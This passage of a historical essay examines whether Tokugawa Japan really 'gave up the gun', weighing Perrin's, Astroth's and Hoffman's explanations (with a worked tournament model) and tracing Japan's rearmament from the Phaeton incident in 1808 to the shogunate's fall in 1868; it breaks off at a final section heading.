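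The gun gained prestige among warriors. A Jesuit who reached Japan in the mid-sixteenth century and died there in 1570 reported that the Japanese thought guns were for cowards, which supports Perrin's case. But between 1608 and 1621 eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls of instruction, and by the end of the period there were more than 200. One text of 1594 told the gunner to recite a sutra over whatever he hit, so that it would become a Buddha. According to Lauro, warriors came to count marksmanship among the traditional martial arts. Tsunayoshi had to urge his samurai to practise archery, riding and swordsmanship as well, because they seem to have liked shooting best. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that warriors loathed the gun and longed to return to the sword.

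Guns also became part of ceremony. The second shogun added a ritual salvo to the New Year celebrations in 1620. Later shoguns had guns carried at funerals and weddings and passed them on as heirlooms. A painted screen of a shogun's heir visiting a shrine in 1642 shows ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. In the 1820s the Dutchman van Overmeer Fischer watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many guns, their cords already lit, that he wondered whether he was watching a military exercise.

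Lauro takes all this as proof that there was no "reversion to the sword". He is right that samurai esteemed guns, but this is much weaker evidence of fighting power. Gunnery schools taught individual accuracy and secret lore, whereas a large army needs hundreds of men who can load and fire together under attack. A lacquered heirloom is also no better a weapon than a plain gun. Perrin was wrong about what samurai felt, but they could be proud of their guns and still fall far behind in using them.

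### Why lords and villagers did not shoot each other

Villagers protested often during the Tokugawa period, and they had guns, but after Shimabara they rarely fired them at anyone. The informal bargain between lords and villagers that Enomoto describes explains this restraint better than the view of Perrin's followers, who inferred from the peaceful protests that the guns had gone.

Both villagers and lords had reasons not to use guns against each other during protests. Protesters usually wanted something limited, such as lower taxes, rather than the overthrow of their lord. A lord who shot his own farmers risked losing his legitimacy in their eyes, and his office if the shogunate heard of disorder. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against villagers unless the villagers had used them first.

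Howell describes the etiquette that developed around protest. Villagers deliberately left their weapons at home and carried sickles, hoes and axes, which marked them as farmers with a farmer's claim on their lord. Town rioters brought saws and awls to break up property. People were still violent in private. A set of seventeenth-century records from Edo lists 300 deaths and injuries, about 250 of them apparently from blades.

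The bargain depended on the social order that had produced it. Bamboo spears and other weapons appeared more often in the last decades of the shogunate, and after 1868 the new government abolished the old ranks, including the outcaste status of people whom commoners shunned as polluted. In 1873 rioters in Mimasaka, in western Japan, attacked villages of former outcastes and killed 18 people, mostly with bamboo spears and guns. Howell links the massacre to the attackers' anger that their victims no longer showed them deference. Far too few new guns can have reached the hills in the five years since the shogunate ended to explain the change. The earlier restraint lay in how people behaved and had little to do with a shortage of weapons.

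### European bans on concealed guns

European rulers also restricted guns in the sixteenth century, often with rules that were stricter on paper than Japan's. They worried most about small weapons that an assassin or robber could hide. The wheellock strikes sparks from a spinning steel wheel and needs no burning cord, so its owner could carry it loaded under a cloak. Emperor Maximilian I banned it in his Austrian lands in 1517. An English act of 1541 outlawed handguns less than a yard long and reserved guns, with some exceptions, for people with an income of £100 a year.

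Armies ignored Maximilian's attempt to suppress the wheellock, and by the middle of the century German cavalry were fighting with wheellock pistols. His successors wanted to keep the guns from robbers while letting their own horsemen use them, and these aims did not conflict.

Guns also spread through civilian life. In *The Firearm Revolution* (2026), Fletcher describes how militia service made guns familiar in western Europe, farmers and bandits then began using them, and crime led other people to want them for protection. Gunmakers depended on the trade for their living. Wars were frequent, and governments wanted enough workshops to expand production when the next one came.

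These laws limit Diamond's claim about Europe, since a prince could forbid his subjects to carry pistols and still keep his army's guns up to date. Japanese rules on farmers' guns had a similar purpose to the European ones. The armies differed, because the shogunate expected no war that would keep its gunmakers busy.

### How the story spread

Perrin's book was read well outside the field of Japanese history. An MIT course assigned four of its chapters and asked students what they could learn from Japan "to save ourselves from destruction and dehumanization" (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2003). Writers on arms control and public health accepted the book's account as fact. Enomoto cites Neil Cooper, a professor of international relations, who wrote that guns had almost totally disappeared from Japanese society, and David Hemenway, a Harvard professor of health policy, who thought that Japan had given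 them up for three centuries.

Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher in Bonn, went furthest in a 2012 chapter. He calls Japan's gun-control programme the most successful and advises governments to make control part of the national ethos, as he thought the Japanese had done by teaching people to see guns as unmanly. He is right that rebels seldom used guns in large numbers, but wrong to conclude that they had none. His advice also assumes that the Japanese held firearms in contempt, which is hard to believe given the gunnery schools and New Year salvos.

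American opponents of gun control used the same history. David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate, agreed that Hideyoshi and the Tokugawa had removed guns from society, but argued that they succeeded because Japan was an island dictatorship, which free countries should not want to copy. Because both sides accepted this account, neither had much reason to check it.

Scholars in Japan also repeated the story. Fujiki complained that some of his colleagues had adopted Perrin's view without going to the archives. Kenki Adachi, a specialist in international relations, built a theory on it, in which a norm against guns took hold by becoming linked to the samurai spirit. Arms control specialists tended to read English books rather than the work of Japanese historians, very little of which was available in English.

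The Nippon Foundation's essay takes a middle position, finding Perrin's reasons unsatisfying but regarding the turn from the gun as a real and momentous event. It says that Japanese firearms specialists dismissed his book over a few minor factual errors. This underrates the critics, because the book calls the country almost gun-free when the villages of a single domain had thousands of guns. The village counts do not contradict the point that most impressed the essay's author, that Japan stopped developing its firearms.

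Modern Japanese gun control began much later, under the Allied occupation, which in 1945 ordered the government to collect all civilian weapons. The government objected at first, then complied, and by the end of March 1946 the police had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 898,000 swords. An ordinance of June 1946 banned private guns except under licence, and a 1958 law, still in force with amendments, kept that principle. In Enomoto's view, the United States laid the foundation for one of the strictest gun laws in the world.

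### The kinds of restraint Japan practised

Of the five kinds of restraint that "giving up the gun" can cover, Japan did not adopt a ban on possession. It licensed villagers' guns and confiscated some, especially under Tsunayoshi, but left warriors' guns alone. Its limits on production were mostly rules about who could make guns and who had to be notified, and the fall in orders after the 1660s was probably due as much to a lack of customers as to these rules. The shogunate also never ended its own gun programme and kept buying guns at Kunitomo.

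The deepest form of restraint was not using guns in domestic conflicts. Lords and villagers kept to this for two centuries, and the Shimabara Rebellion was the last large-scale failure before the 1860s. Because the restraint was between a government and its subjects, it did not leave Japan vulnerable to foreign enemies.

The part of Perrin's story that survives the criticism is that Japan stopped improving the gun. In the 1850s Japanese gunners still lit their powder with a burning cord, as their ancestors had at Osaka in 1615, and a European army could have exploited that. But the lack of improvement counts as restraint only if somebody in Japan chose it.

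## Why Japanese guns stopped improving

Tokugawa gunsmiths kept working on the matchlock into the 1850s. At Kunitomo they gradually made barrels narrower and lighter and added screws to the locks, according to MLIT. But the gun still needed a burning cord, which a soldier had to keep lit and away from his powder. The cord's glow also revealed his position at night. European infantry had switched to flintlocks by the early eighteenth century, but Japanese armies never did.

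Alexander Astroth argued in a 2013 article that the shogunate deliberately stopped the gun's development to keep the lords weak. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argued in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) that unification left Japan's rulers without an opponent, so none of them had a reason to pay for better weapons. Japan is a case of technological restraint if Astroth is right, but it may not be if Hoffman is.

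### The case for a deliberate halt

*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes passages in which Astroth says the shogunate's controls kept the lords from getting guns at home or from abroad. Once the lords had no guns, he says, the shogunate no longer needed to make any itself. He denies that peace made guns irrelevant.

This last step brings Astroth's account close to Hoffman's, since in both the shogun stopped improving guns because he had nobody left to outgun. Astroth and Hoffman disagree about whether regulations disarmed the shogun's rivals or whether he had already beaten them in the wars that ended in 1615.

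The regulations were too weak to have the effect Astroth attributes to them, since the lords were the main customers of Sakai's gunsmiths. Collectors make the same objection. BIG (2018) shared Astroth's article in *not giving up the gun*, a thread on a forum about Japanese arms, and several members replied with counterexamples. The lord of Okayama ordered guns from Sakai and later from Bizen, his own province. The domain of Yonezawa made guns partly in secret. Smiths in many domains also worked on matchlocks for long-range shooting, and one member owns an example from 1864 that he considers perfect of its kind. These are enthusiasts' remarks, but they agree with the Sakai guild's papers.

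A weaker version of Astroth's claim is easier to defend: restrictions on guns and gunsmiths could slow the spread of new designs even while lords kept buying old ones. Designs improve when smiths see each other's work and copy what succeeds. The Kunitomo smiths were forbidden to teach outsiders, and a smith in a hidden workshop had good reason not to advertise. One forum member suggests that this is why so few surviving guns are signed or dated. The shogunate also banned the air gun within a year after Kunitomo Ikkansai built one.

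But European rulers also restricted guns, and European guns kept improving. Regulation alone therefore can't explain the halt.

### Two rulers and a prize

Hoffman's explanation uses a tournament model in which two rulers compete for a prize, such as a province, a throne or glory, worth P to each of them. To fight at all, a ruler must pay a fixed cost b for things like a tax administration or a fleet. He then chooses how much military effort to make. Each unit of effort costs one ruler c1 and the other c2, where c1 ≤ c2. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so one who supplies 60 of 100 units has a 60 percent chance. If only one ruler is willing to fight, he pays b and takes the prize unopposed.

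When both fight, each adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. Total effort then comes to

Z = P/(c1 + c2).

The ruler with the higher cost wins with probability c1/(c1 + c2). After paying for his effort, he can expect to gain P × (c1/(c1 + c2))², less the fixed cost b. He fights only if the result is not negative, which means

P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)².

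His opponent always expects at least as much, so both fight whenever the weaker one finds it worthwhile.

Innovation is a by-product of war, as armies try things and copy what works. Hoffman models each unit of effort as a random draw from a range of possible improvements, and rulers keep the best one they draw. The range has a maximum because people can only invent what the knowledge of their time allows. If all improvements in the range are equally likely, the best of Z draws averages Z/(Z + 1) of the maximum.

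Suppose two lords are fighting over a prize P = 10, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1 (c1 = c2 = 1). They live a few days' march apart and need no fleet, so let the fixed cost of war, b, be 1. They go to war because the prize is worth more than the required minimum of 4. Each supplies 2.5 units of effort, has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Total effort is 5, and the expected best innovation is 5/6 of the maximum.

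Now suppose one lord has defeated all the others, so the only rivals left are overseas. Fighting them takes ships and long supply lines, which raises b to 3. If both sides fought, each would expect 5 − 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The prize would have to be worth 12 to justify fighting, but it is still worth only 10, so nobody fights, Z is zero and there is no innovation. This result doesn't depend on any change in the gun or in rulers' opinions of it.

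Hoffman's formula is also consistent with most of Astroth's facts. Suppose the rival is a lord inside Japan, so b is still 1, but the shogunate's rules on ships and guns, along with the expense of attendance at Edo, have made each unit of effort cost him three times what it costs the shogun. The prize would have to be worth 16 for him to rebel, so with a prize of 10 he doesn't. Costs a little over twice the shogun's would be enough to deter him. The rules would then have helped to stop the gun's development by making rebellion not worth attempting, even if lords could still buy matchlocks and no official ever suppressed a new design.

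| Situation (P = 10) | b | c1 and c2 | Smallest prize worth a war | Total effort Z | Expected best innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals nearby | 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 5 | 5/6 of maximum |
| Rivals only overseas | 3 | 1 and 1 | 12 | 0 | none |
| A lord held down by the shogunate | 1 | 1 and 3 | 16 | 0 | none |
| Equal rivals, both with high costs | 1 | 5 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 of maximum |

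### Europe and India

Hoffman's main evidence comes from Europe, where the leading powers fought one another through most of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and no ruler came close to defeating the rest. Between 1600 and 1750 the rate at which a French infantryman could fire rose at least sixfold, or about 1.2 per cent a year, at a time when output per worker in most trades hardly grew. New locks account for only part of the gain, since drill and ready-made cartridges also made soldiers faster. This fits the idea of learning by doing, because armies learn how to drill by fighting.

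Japan had the same conditions before 1600. Dozens of lords competed at close quarters, and they took up the gun within a generation of its arrival. Historians now doubt the story that Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who began the unification of Japan, had his gunners fire in rotating volleys at the battle of Nagashino in 1575, which weakens some of the evidence for the lords' inventiveness. But it is clear that they adopted guns quickly and that improvement slowed after unification.

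India is a harder case for the view that war by itself improves weapons. Its rulers fought constantly in the eighteenth century, yet they contributed little to the development of the gun and mostly adopted weapons and methods from Europeans. Hoffman argues that Indian rulers found it politically costly to raise money and men, and that quarrels within ruling families made victory less valuable. In the formula, raising both rulers' costs in the same proportion reduces total effort but doesn't change the decision to fight, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of c2 to c1. With c1 = c2 = 5, the two rulers still go to war, but Z falls from 5 to 1.

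This reconciles the model with the evidence, perhaps a little too easily. Nobody can observe P or b directly, and a historian who chooses them afterwards can explain almost any outcome. The costs c1 and c2 are easier to check, because a ruler who can raise money cheaply usually collects more tax. Japan is also a better test than India, because the change in Japan came at a known date and historians can identify its cause, the defeat of every domestic rival, without the model.

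The kind of enemy also affects how much guns improve. Ming China fought mainly against mounted nomads on its northern frontier. Early guns were less useful against them than against infantry and forts, so even heavy spending did less to improve the guns.

### Government before guns

In *Guns and Government* (1995), the military historian Stephen Morillo asks how rulers became able to raise large armies. One well-known answer, from the historian Geoffrey Parker, is guns. Parker argues that cannon made old castles useless, the new fortresses took larger armies to besiege, and larger armies forced governments to become more efficient. This is hard to test in Europe because guns and stronger states developed together over centuries. But the European-style gun arrived suddenly in Japan in the 1540s, so Morillo can look at what had already changed by then.

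He finds that Japanese warfare had changed a good deal before guns became important. From the late fifteenth century, lords surveyed their land, moved their warriors into castle towns and paid them in rice or cash instead of estates. They also recruited villagers as foot soldiers. One lord's house rules, from about 1481, state that a sword worth 10,000 cash will not beat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each. Armies had once numbered in the hundreds and rarely in the thousands. By the 1550s, when guns still mattered little in battle, a single domain's army could reach 10,000 or more. Lords then gave guns to infantry already used to obeying orders.

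The early evidence is thin, as Morillo admits for the years just after 1477, and some of his best figures are late. The Chōsokabe family of Tosa fielded 7,000 men in the 1560s and 36,000 by 1585, when guns were common. His case depends on this growth having continued an earlier trend, which the land surveys and the new ways of paying warriors make likely. Cannon, which are central to Parker's account, also had little influence in Japan.

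After 1600 the domains kept their own armies, treasuries and armouries, in what Morillo calls a carefully managed federation. Morillo's comparison adds to Hoffman's account of the halt by stressing that guns stopped improving even though these separate units remained. Having many armed governments is therefore not enough to keep weapons improving if those governments don't expect to fight one another. Morillo also treats the closing of the country as secondary, because military competition at home had already ended.

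However, he gives the rulers a larger part than Hoffman does. "Change was no longer in the interest of the rulers of Japan," he writes, because they wanted stability and to keep the position they had won. In his account, they used new weapons and methods only as far as they needed to secure power, then used that power to contain the disruption. His view of their motive is close to Astroth's, but it doesn't require a campaign against guns, because a government that wants everything to stay as it is may decline to pay for anything new.

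European governments were strong too, and some of them wanted stability just as much, but they couldn't stop improving their guns because a neighbour might not stop. Strong government explains why Japanese lords could use guns so effectively in the 1570s and why the shogunate could keep the peace after 1615. After that, Japan differed from Europe in having no rivals.

### The flintlock

Dutch traders offered the shogun a gift of flintlock pistols in 1643, a century after the matchlock's arrival, but according to Perrin he was not interested. Flintlocks remained rare in Japan for the next two hundred years. Forgotten Weapons' article *Tanegashima* attributes this to the closing of the country. However, the Dutch made their offer after they had moved to Dejima, so the new gun reached Japan anyway. According to SamuraiWiki, Japanese smiths also knew of flintlocks and occasionally made them.

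Some smiths had also tried other ways to fire a gun without a match cord. In the forum thread, Ian Bottomley, a specialist in Japanese arms, describes an early flint gun, found in Mexico, with three revolving barrels and traces of the Tokugawa crest. He suspects it was a failure that a Japanese embassy gave away on its way to Europe in the 1610s. He also describes Japanese wheellocks with a spiral spring inside the wheel, which was neater than the European spring and chain. But the wheel sat apart from the powder pan, and the copy Bottomley built never threw sparks into the priming. He thinks it would have worked if the smiths had set the wheel into the pan, as Europeans did. An army that needed the gun would probably have paid someone to make that change.

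Astroth's theory explains why lords might have gone without flintlocks, but it does not easily explain why the shogun did. No rule stopped him from equipping his own troops with them, and a ruler who feared his lords should have wanted the better gun. He may have feared that it would spread. His advantage over the lords lay in numbers and in his control of gunmaking, and once his smiths could make flintlocks, the lords would try to learn the method, as Sendai did with the matchlock. The air gun ban suggests that the shogunate sometimes preferred that nobody have better guns. But showing that it did so in 1643 would take a record of what the shogun or his officials said about the pistols, and Perrin's remark that the shogun was not interested points to indifference.

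Hoffman's account fits indifference to better guns well, but it fits hunters and farmers less well, because they fired guns every year even in peacetime. A flintlock would have spared a boar hunter the smell and glow of a matchlock's burning cord. For these users, the licensing rules probably mattered more than the lack of war, because they made a village gun hard to replace. Shooters may also have had a technical reason to keep the matchlock. SamuraiWiki suggests that it had less recoil. Recoil depends mainly on the charge and the weight of the gun, but a flintlock's hammer does strike hard enough to disturb the aim before the shot. That matters much more to a hunter or a gunnery school than to infantry firing in volleys.

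The best explanation differs between armies and villages. The lack of an enemy is enough to explain why the shogun and the lords did not re-equip their armies, while licensing and the habits of marksmen help to explain why civilians did not take the lead in improving guns.

### What the model leaves out

Hoffman's model also does not account for copying. In the model, innovations come from rulers' own military effort, but Japan could have copied the flintlock, as it had copied the matchlock. Copying costs much less than inventing, so a ruler only slightly worried about the future might pay for it. The model excludes this possibility because its rulers either fight or spend nothing on arms.

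Real governments arm in peacetime to deter enemies. The shogunate bought guns at Kunitomo every year, and Sakai's business grew for fifty years after the shogunate came to power. So, unlike in the example, military spending never fell to zero. The money bought more guns of the same kind, which suggests that the halt in improvement had less to do with how much rulers spent than with the lack of battles in which to discover their weapons' flaws.

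The model also has only two rulers, who know each other's costs. The shogun faced more than two hundred lords, and several weak ones could combine against him. His hostages and checkpoints make more sense as a defence against alliances than against any single lord. These measures also show that he could partly choose b and the costs of effort, which are fixed in Hoffman's example. Rulers also make mistakes, as Hideyoshi did when he judged Korea and China worth a war overseas.

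### Whether the halt was restraint

The halt counts as restraint only if somebody decided on it. The shogunate made many decisions about who could own and make guns, but its only known decisions about a new kind of gun were to refuse a gift of Dutch pistols in 1643 and to ban air guns in 1820. Refusing a gift is weak evidence of a policy, and the ban came long after European armies had given up the matchlock. In Hoffman's model, rulers choose whether to fight, and guns improve or stagnate as a result, without anyone making a decision about guns.

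On present evidence, the halt in gun design was closer to neglect than to restraint, though there was some deliberate control of the smiths and one clear ban on a new weapon. This makes Japan a weaker example for people who hope governments can choose to hold a technology back, since the shogunate was not strongly tempted to build better guns.

Hoffman's explanation also changes what the case can show about the insulation hypothesis. In Diamond's version, isolation let Japan keep a militarily harmful preference that its neighbours would otherwise have exploited. In Hoffman's, guns stopped improving because Japan had no rivals, and the samurai's tastes hardly matter. The hypothesis concerns restraint over a useful technology, but better guns were of little use to a ruler with nobody to fight. Isolation removed most of the reason to improve guns as well as the danger of falling behind, so Japan's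 two peaceful centuries can't show whether a government could have resisted a weapon it badly wanted.

The two explanations imply different endings to the halt. If guns stopped improving because Japan had no enemy to fight, its rulers should have sought better ones soon after a foreign navy came within reach, without first having to repeal a ban. If the halt came from the shogunate's efforts to keep the lords weak, the shogunate should have hesitated to let them rearm even then, because the lords might one day use the new guns against it.

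## Western warships and Japan's rearmament, 1808–1868

Foreign warships reached Japan well before Perry did. In October 1808 the British frigate Phaeton sailed into Nagasaki harbour under a Dutch flag, hunting for Dutch merchant ships during the war against Napoleon. She carried 48 guns and about 250 men, according to Samurai Archives' *Phaeton Incident*, which follows an article by the historian Noell Wilson. The domain of Saga was on guard that year and was supposed to keep 1,000 men at the harbour through the trading season. But no Dutch ship had come, so most of the garrison had gone home, leaving 50 or 60. The largest Japanese cannon nearby fired a 12-pound ball, and most of the cannon were about a century old. The Phaeton had 38 guns that fired 18-pound balls and eight that fired 32-pound balls.

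In 1808 the crew of the British warship Phaeton seized the Dutchmen who came out to greet them at Nagasaki and threatened to burn the ships in the harbour unless they got water and food. The Nagasaki magistrate, Matsudaira Yasuhira, had no troops of his own. He sent the supplies, the Phaeton left the next morning, and he killed himself that night. A few hours later 8,000 men arrived from the neighbouring domain of Fukuoka.

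Matsudaira's account blamed the missing soldiers and didn't mention the old cannon. The shogunate put the lord of Saga under house arrest and ordered both domains to double their ammunition at Nagasaki. They supplied less than half of what it demanded, and even that was more than they had powder to fire. The shogunate couldn't get its lords to man the old guns in the harbour, which suggests that it had stopped expecting an enemy, not that it was suppressing better guns.

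The Phaeton was one of several Western visitors. University of Delaware's *External Threats to the Bakuhan System* lists Russian missions in 1792 and 1804 and then British whalers off the coast near Edo. In 1825 the shogunate ordered the lords to fire on any Western ship that approached, apart from the Dutch at Nagasaki. In 1837, gunners obeyed by driving off the Morrison, an unarmed American merchant ship bringing home shipwrecked Japanese sailors. The order cost little because it required no new weapons, but it could work only as long as the visitors were whalers and merchants.

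### Takashima's musketeers

Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842. Merchants brought the news to Nagasaki, and in 1842 the shogunate withdrew its 1825 order and let officials give foreign ships fuel and water.

Before the war began, Takashima Shūhan, a wealthy Nagasaki official, had already bought weapons from the Dutch and opened a school of Western gunnery in 1834, according to MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon*. Romanchev (2024) writes in *Guns for the Samurai*, a Russian study of the arms trade, that by 1840 Takashima had a corps of about 300 men with Dutch muskets and cannon. The next year he demonstrated the corps to shogunal officials on a field outside Edo. The officials were impressed and bought his guns, but the shogunate arrested him in 1842. MLIT attributes the arrest to his advocacy of Western technology, while Romanchev says he was charged with exceeding his authority.

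Many samurai marksmen also disliked the new guns, which misfired often and disturbed their aim. Adopting the musket properly meant retraining these marksmen to fire together in ranks. Hoya, in *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*, a historian's lecture on the rearmament, traces this change to Takashima's style of gunnery. Jaundrill (2016), in *Samurai to Soldier*, treats the conscript army Japan created in the 1870s as the end of a long process of such experiments rather than a fresh start.

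### Perry and the end of the ship ban

In 1846 an American commodore, James Biddle, anchored near Edo with a 90-gun ship and a smaller one to ask for trade. The shogunate refused, and because the wind was against him, Japanese guard boats had to tow him out to sea. *The Battle of Shimonoseki Strait, Japan, 1863* (Cox 2021), a US Navy history, compares this with Perry's arrival in July 1853. Perry had four ships with 73 guns. Two of the ships were steamers, which could go straight past the guard boats whatever the wind. Some of the guns fired explosive shells, and wooden boats and houses had no protection against them. Edo had about a million people and got much of its food by sea.

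Perry left after nine days, promising to return for an answer. Ten days later Abe Masahiro, the shogunate's senior minister, called in an official from Saga. According to The Japan Times (2018), he asked whether the domain could make about 200 iron cannon for the shogunate.

Saga was a sensible choice. It had begun to study Western gunnery some twenty years after its humiliation in 1808, according to Takeo City's *The Phaeton Incident*, and around 1850 it built a reverberatory furnace from a Dutch manual. In such a furnace, the fuel burns in a separate chamber and the flames pass over the iron beneath a curved roof that reflects their heat, so a founder can melt enough iron for a large gun without mixing it with the fuel. Egawa Tan'an, a shogunal magistrate who had studied under Takashima, started another at Nirayama, south-west of Edo, in 1853. Workers finished it in 1857, two years after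 his death.

The shogunate freed Takashima in 1853 and made him an instructor. Within months of Perry's visit, it ended the ban on large ships and ordered warships from the Dutch. The Dutch opened a naval school at Nagasaki in 1855 with twenty instructors.

Japan's quick turn to new guns after 1853 fits Hoffman's view that its guns had stopped improving because Japan had no enemy to fight. The shogunate's fear of the lords, which Astroth stresses, better explains the ban on large ships, because the shogunate kept the ban for 45 years after the Phaeton entered Nagasaki in 1808. Takashima's arrest also fits that fear.

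Perry returned in February 1854 with eight ships and 1,600 men, and the shogunate opened two ports to American vessels. In 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States and four European powers. The Japanese came to call them unequal because foreigners accused of crimes in Japan were tried by their own consuls, and because Japan could no longer set its own tariffs.

### How large the gap was

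In 1840 Japanese armies still relied on matchlocks, while European armies were replacing their flintlocks with percussion muskets, in which a hammer strikes a small explosive cap. These were still smoothbores and usually missed targets more than 200 yards away. Rifles, whose spiral grooves spin the bullet, were far more accurate but slow to load, because the soldier had to hammer a tight bullet down the barrel. In the late 1840s the French officer Claude Minié solved this with a hollow-based bullet that slid down easily and expanded into the grooves when the gun fired.

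Hoya reproduces a British trial in which twenty men each fired ten shots from every distance at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide.

| Distance | Hits with a smoothbore percussion musket | Hits with a Minié rifle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| 200 yards | 42.5% | 80% |
| 300 yards | 16% | 55% |
| 400 yards | 4.5% | 52.5% |

Satsuma held its own trial in 1865. Its matchlock masters fired repeatedly at a metal plate about three feet square from 200 yards away. They mostly missed, and the few hits left faint white marks. Then an eleven-year-old boy fired an American breech-loading rifle, and every bullet sank halfway into the plate. The Western gunners who staged the trial obviously wanted to embarrass their rivals, but the result agrees with the British figures.

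Minié-type rifles were new in Europe as well. Britain adopted its standard one, the Enfield, in 1853, the year Perry arrived in Japan. Even if Japan had adopted flintlocks in 1643, it would have faced him with muskets that were about to become obsolete.

### Kagoshima and Shimonoseki

The treaties angered many samurai, who took up the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians". In September 1862 retainers of Satsuma killed a British merchant, Charles Richardson, who had got in the way of their lord's father on the highway. Britain demanded £100,000 from the shogunate and £25,000 from Satsuma, but only the shogunate paid.

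In August 1863 seven British ships with 89 guns went to Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma domain, and seized three steamers that the domain had bought. According to the naval historian's account in *W.L. Clowes on the Anglo-Japanese hostilities of 1863*, Satsuma had about 88 guns and mortars on shore, which opened fire as a typhoon came in. One shot killed both the flagship's captain and her commander. A 10-inch shell killed seven men at a single gun, and the breech of a new British gun blew out. The British had 13 dead and 50 wounded. Samurai Archives' *Bombardment of Kagoshima* gives Satsuma's dead as five.

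Satsuma had fewer casualties than the British. But the British burned the steamers, and fire spread through the evacuated town, destroying about 500 houses. *Mr. Pruyn to Mr. Seward*, the American minister's report to Washington, adds that the foundry and machine shops also burned. Satsuma paid the indemnity a few months later.

Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, had meanwhile acted on an order from the emperor to expel foreigners. From June 1863 it fired on ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and hit the Dutch warship Medusa 31 times. Chōshū had bought its three armed vessels from Americans, along with five modern 8-inch guns. In July a single American warship, the Wyoming, sank two of the three vessels in little more than an hour and lost five of its crew. Chōshū raised the ships, repaired its forts and carried on.

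In September 1864 Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States sent 17 warships with about 300 guns against Chōshū's batteries at Shimonoseki. Kuper, the fleet's commander, writes in *Operations in the Straits of Simono Seki* that on the first day his ships opened fire in the early afternoon and had silenced the main batteries by half past five. Landing parties then took the forts and carried off 62 guns. The allies lost 12 dead and 60 wounded, and the despatch printed in The London Gazette records Chōshū's promise to build no more batteries.

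According to the University of Texas' *Foreign Troops occupy Chōshū shore batteries*, the ease of this defeat led two young Chōshū samurai, Itō Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, to rethink their view of the "barbarians". Both men later led the national government. The defeat also brought Chōshū closer to Britain. Satsuma turned to European machinery and arms too, and the two domains, which had fought the foreigners hardest, became some of their most eager customers.

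### Buying an army

Japan's gunmakers could still produce muskets in quantity. Hoya reports an 1855 plan to make 10,000 at a shogunal armoury in Edo, and gunnery teachers working under contract had finished 8,000 by 1861. Most Dutch-pattern muskets in Japan were made there. Minié rifles were harder to make, though Egawa's workshop planned to make 2,000 copies of an American one. Japanese workshops could not make breech-loading rifles or the steel and wrought-iron cannon that Western foundries were starting to produce.

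So the domains and the shogunate imported small arms. Romanchev combines Japanese and English-language research to give the number landed at the main ports. His totals for 1865 and 1866 leave out Yokohama, but the table below includes it.

| Year | All ports | Yokohama | Nagasaki | Kobe and Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 5,817 | 5,817 | no figure | – |
| 1864 | 11,568 | 11,568 | no figure | – |
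| 1865 | 82,693 | 56,843 | 25,850 | – |
| 1866 | about 74,600 | about 53,000 | 21,620 | – |
| 1867 | 167,700 | 102,333 | 65,367 | – |
| 1868 | 156,835 | 106,036 | 36,514 | 14,285 |
| 1869 | 107,776 | 58,613 | 19,163 | 30,000 |

Japan imported about 607,000 guns in seven years, though the Yokohama figure for 1866 is an estimate because a fire destroyed the books. In 1867 alone it imported nearly as many guns as the whole country is usually thought to have owned under the Tokugawa. When the new government collected the domains' guns after the civil war, it counted 370,402, four-fifths of them muzzle-loading rifles.

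Guns were plentiful because the American Civil War had just ended. About 900,000 Enfields had gone to the United States during the war, and dealers shipped many of the surplus rifles to Japan through Hong Kong and Shanghai. According to Hellyer and Fuess (2020), in *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration*, Western merchants sold to several sides at once, and demand for arms overshadowed all other foreign trade.

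Chōshū went furthest in changing how its soldiers fought. From 1863 it formed mixed units of samurai and commoners. A samurai from another domain who watched them in 1866 saw no spears. He described men who ran forward together, scattered behind cover to fire, and rotated fresh troops into the line until after dark.

### Why rearmament brought down the shogunate

The shogunate could not defend the whole coast, so it needed the lords to arm. But its power over them had rested on keeping them short of money, ships and foreign contacts, and it gave up these controls one by one. It lifted the ship ban in 1853, and in 1859 a senior official let the lords buy weapons at the open ports. At the end of 1862 the shogunate released them from alternate residence in Edo, and their wives and heirs went home. In Hoffman's terms, a lord's military effort became much cheaper relative to the shogun's, and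 rebellion became worth considering.

In 1863 the shogunate tried to take back control of the arms trade, but by then it was too weak to enforce it. Satsuma got permission in 1866 to buy 10,000 rifles. It also passed on about 4,300 rifles and 3,000 older muskets to Chōshū, which the shogunate was preparing to attack. The attack, in the summer of 1866, failed badly.

The shogunate lost political authority along with its military controls. In 1853 Abe had asked the lords for their opinion of Perry's demands, which no shogunate had done before. Cox counts 19 for, 19 against, 14 vague, seven for temporary concessions and two with no preference. Kodet (2021), in *Great Britain, the Great Powers, and the Shimonoseki Incident*, calls the consultation a great mistake because it cast doubt on the shogunate's ability to govern, and thinks it made matters worse by involving the emperor's court. The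 shogunate then had to answer for lords it couldn't control. After Shimonoseki, the allies charged it $3 million for the actions of Chōshū, its own enemy.

In January 1868 troops from Satsuma and Chōshū defeated a larger Tokugawa army at Toba and Fushimi, outside Kyoto, and the shogunate collapsed. Romanchev credits the Tokugawa with about 75,000 modern weapons, the most of any party, and Satsuma, Chōshū and their closest allies with up to 60,000. Totman, whom he quotes, thinks the victors had their best rifles in the right place at the right time. The import figures are therefore more useful as evidence that the shogunate could no longer decide alone who could arm than as a measure of who was stronger. Howell (2023) argues in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* that military reform and new weapons both resulted from the collapse and helped to speed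 it up. Shortage of money and division over the succession also weakened the regime. The shogunate could not have defended the coast without letting its lords arm, but it could not be sure of controlling them once they had.

### Was Japan punished for its restraint?

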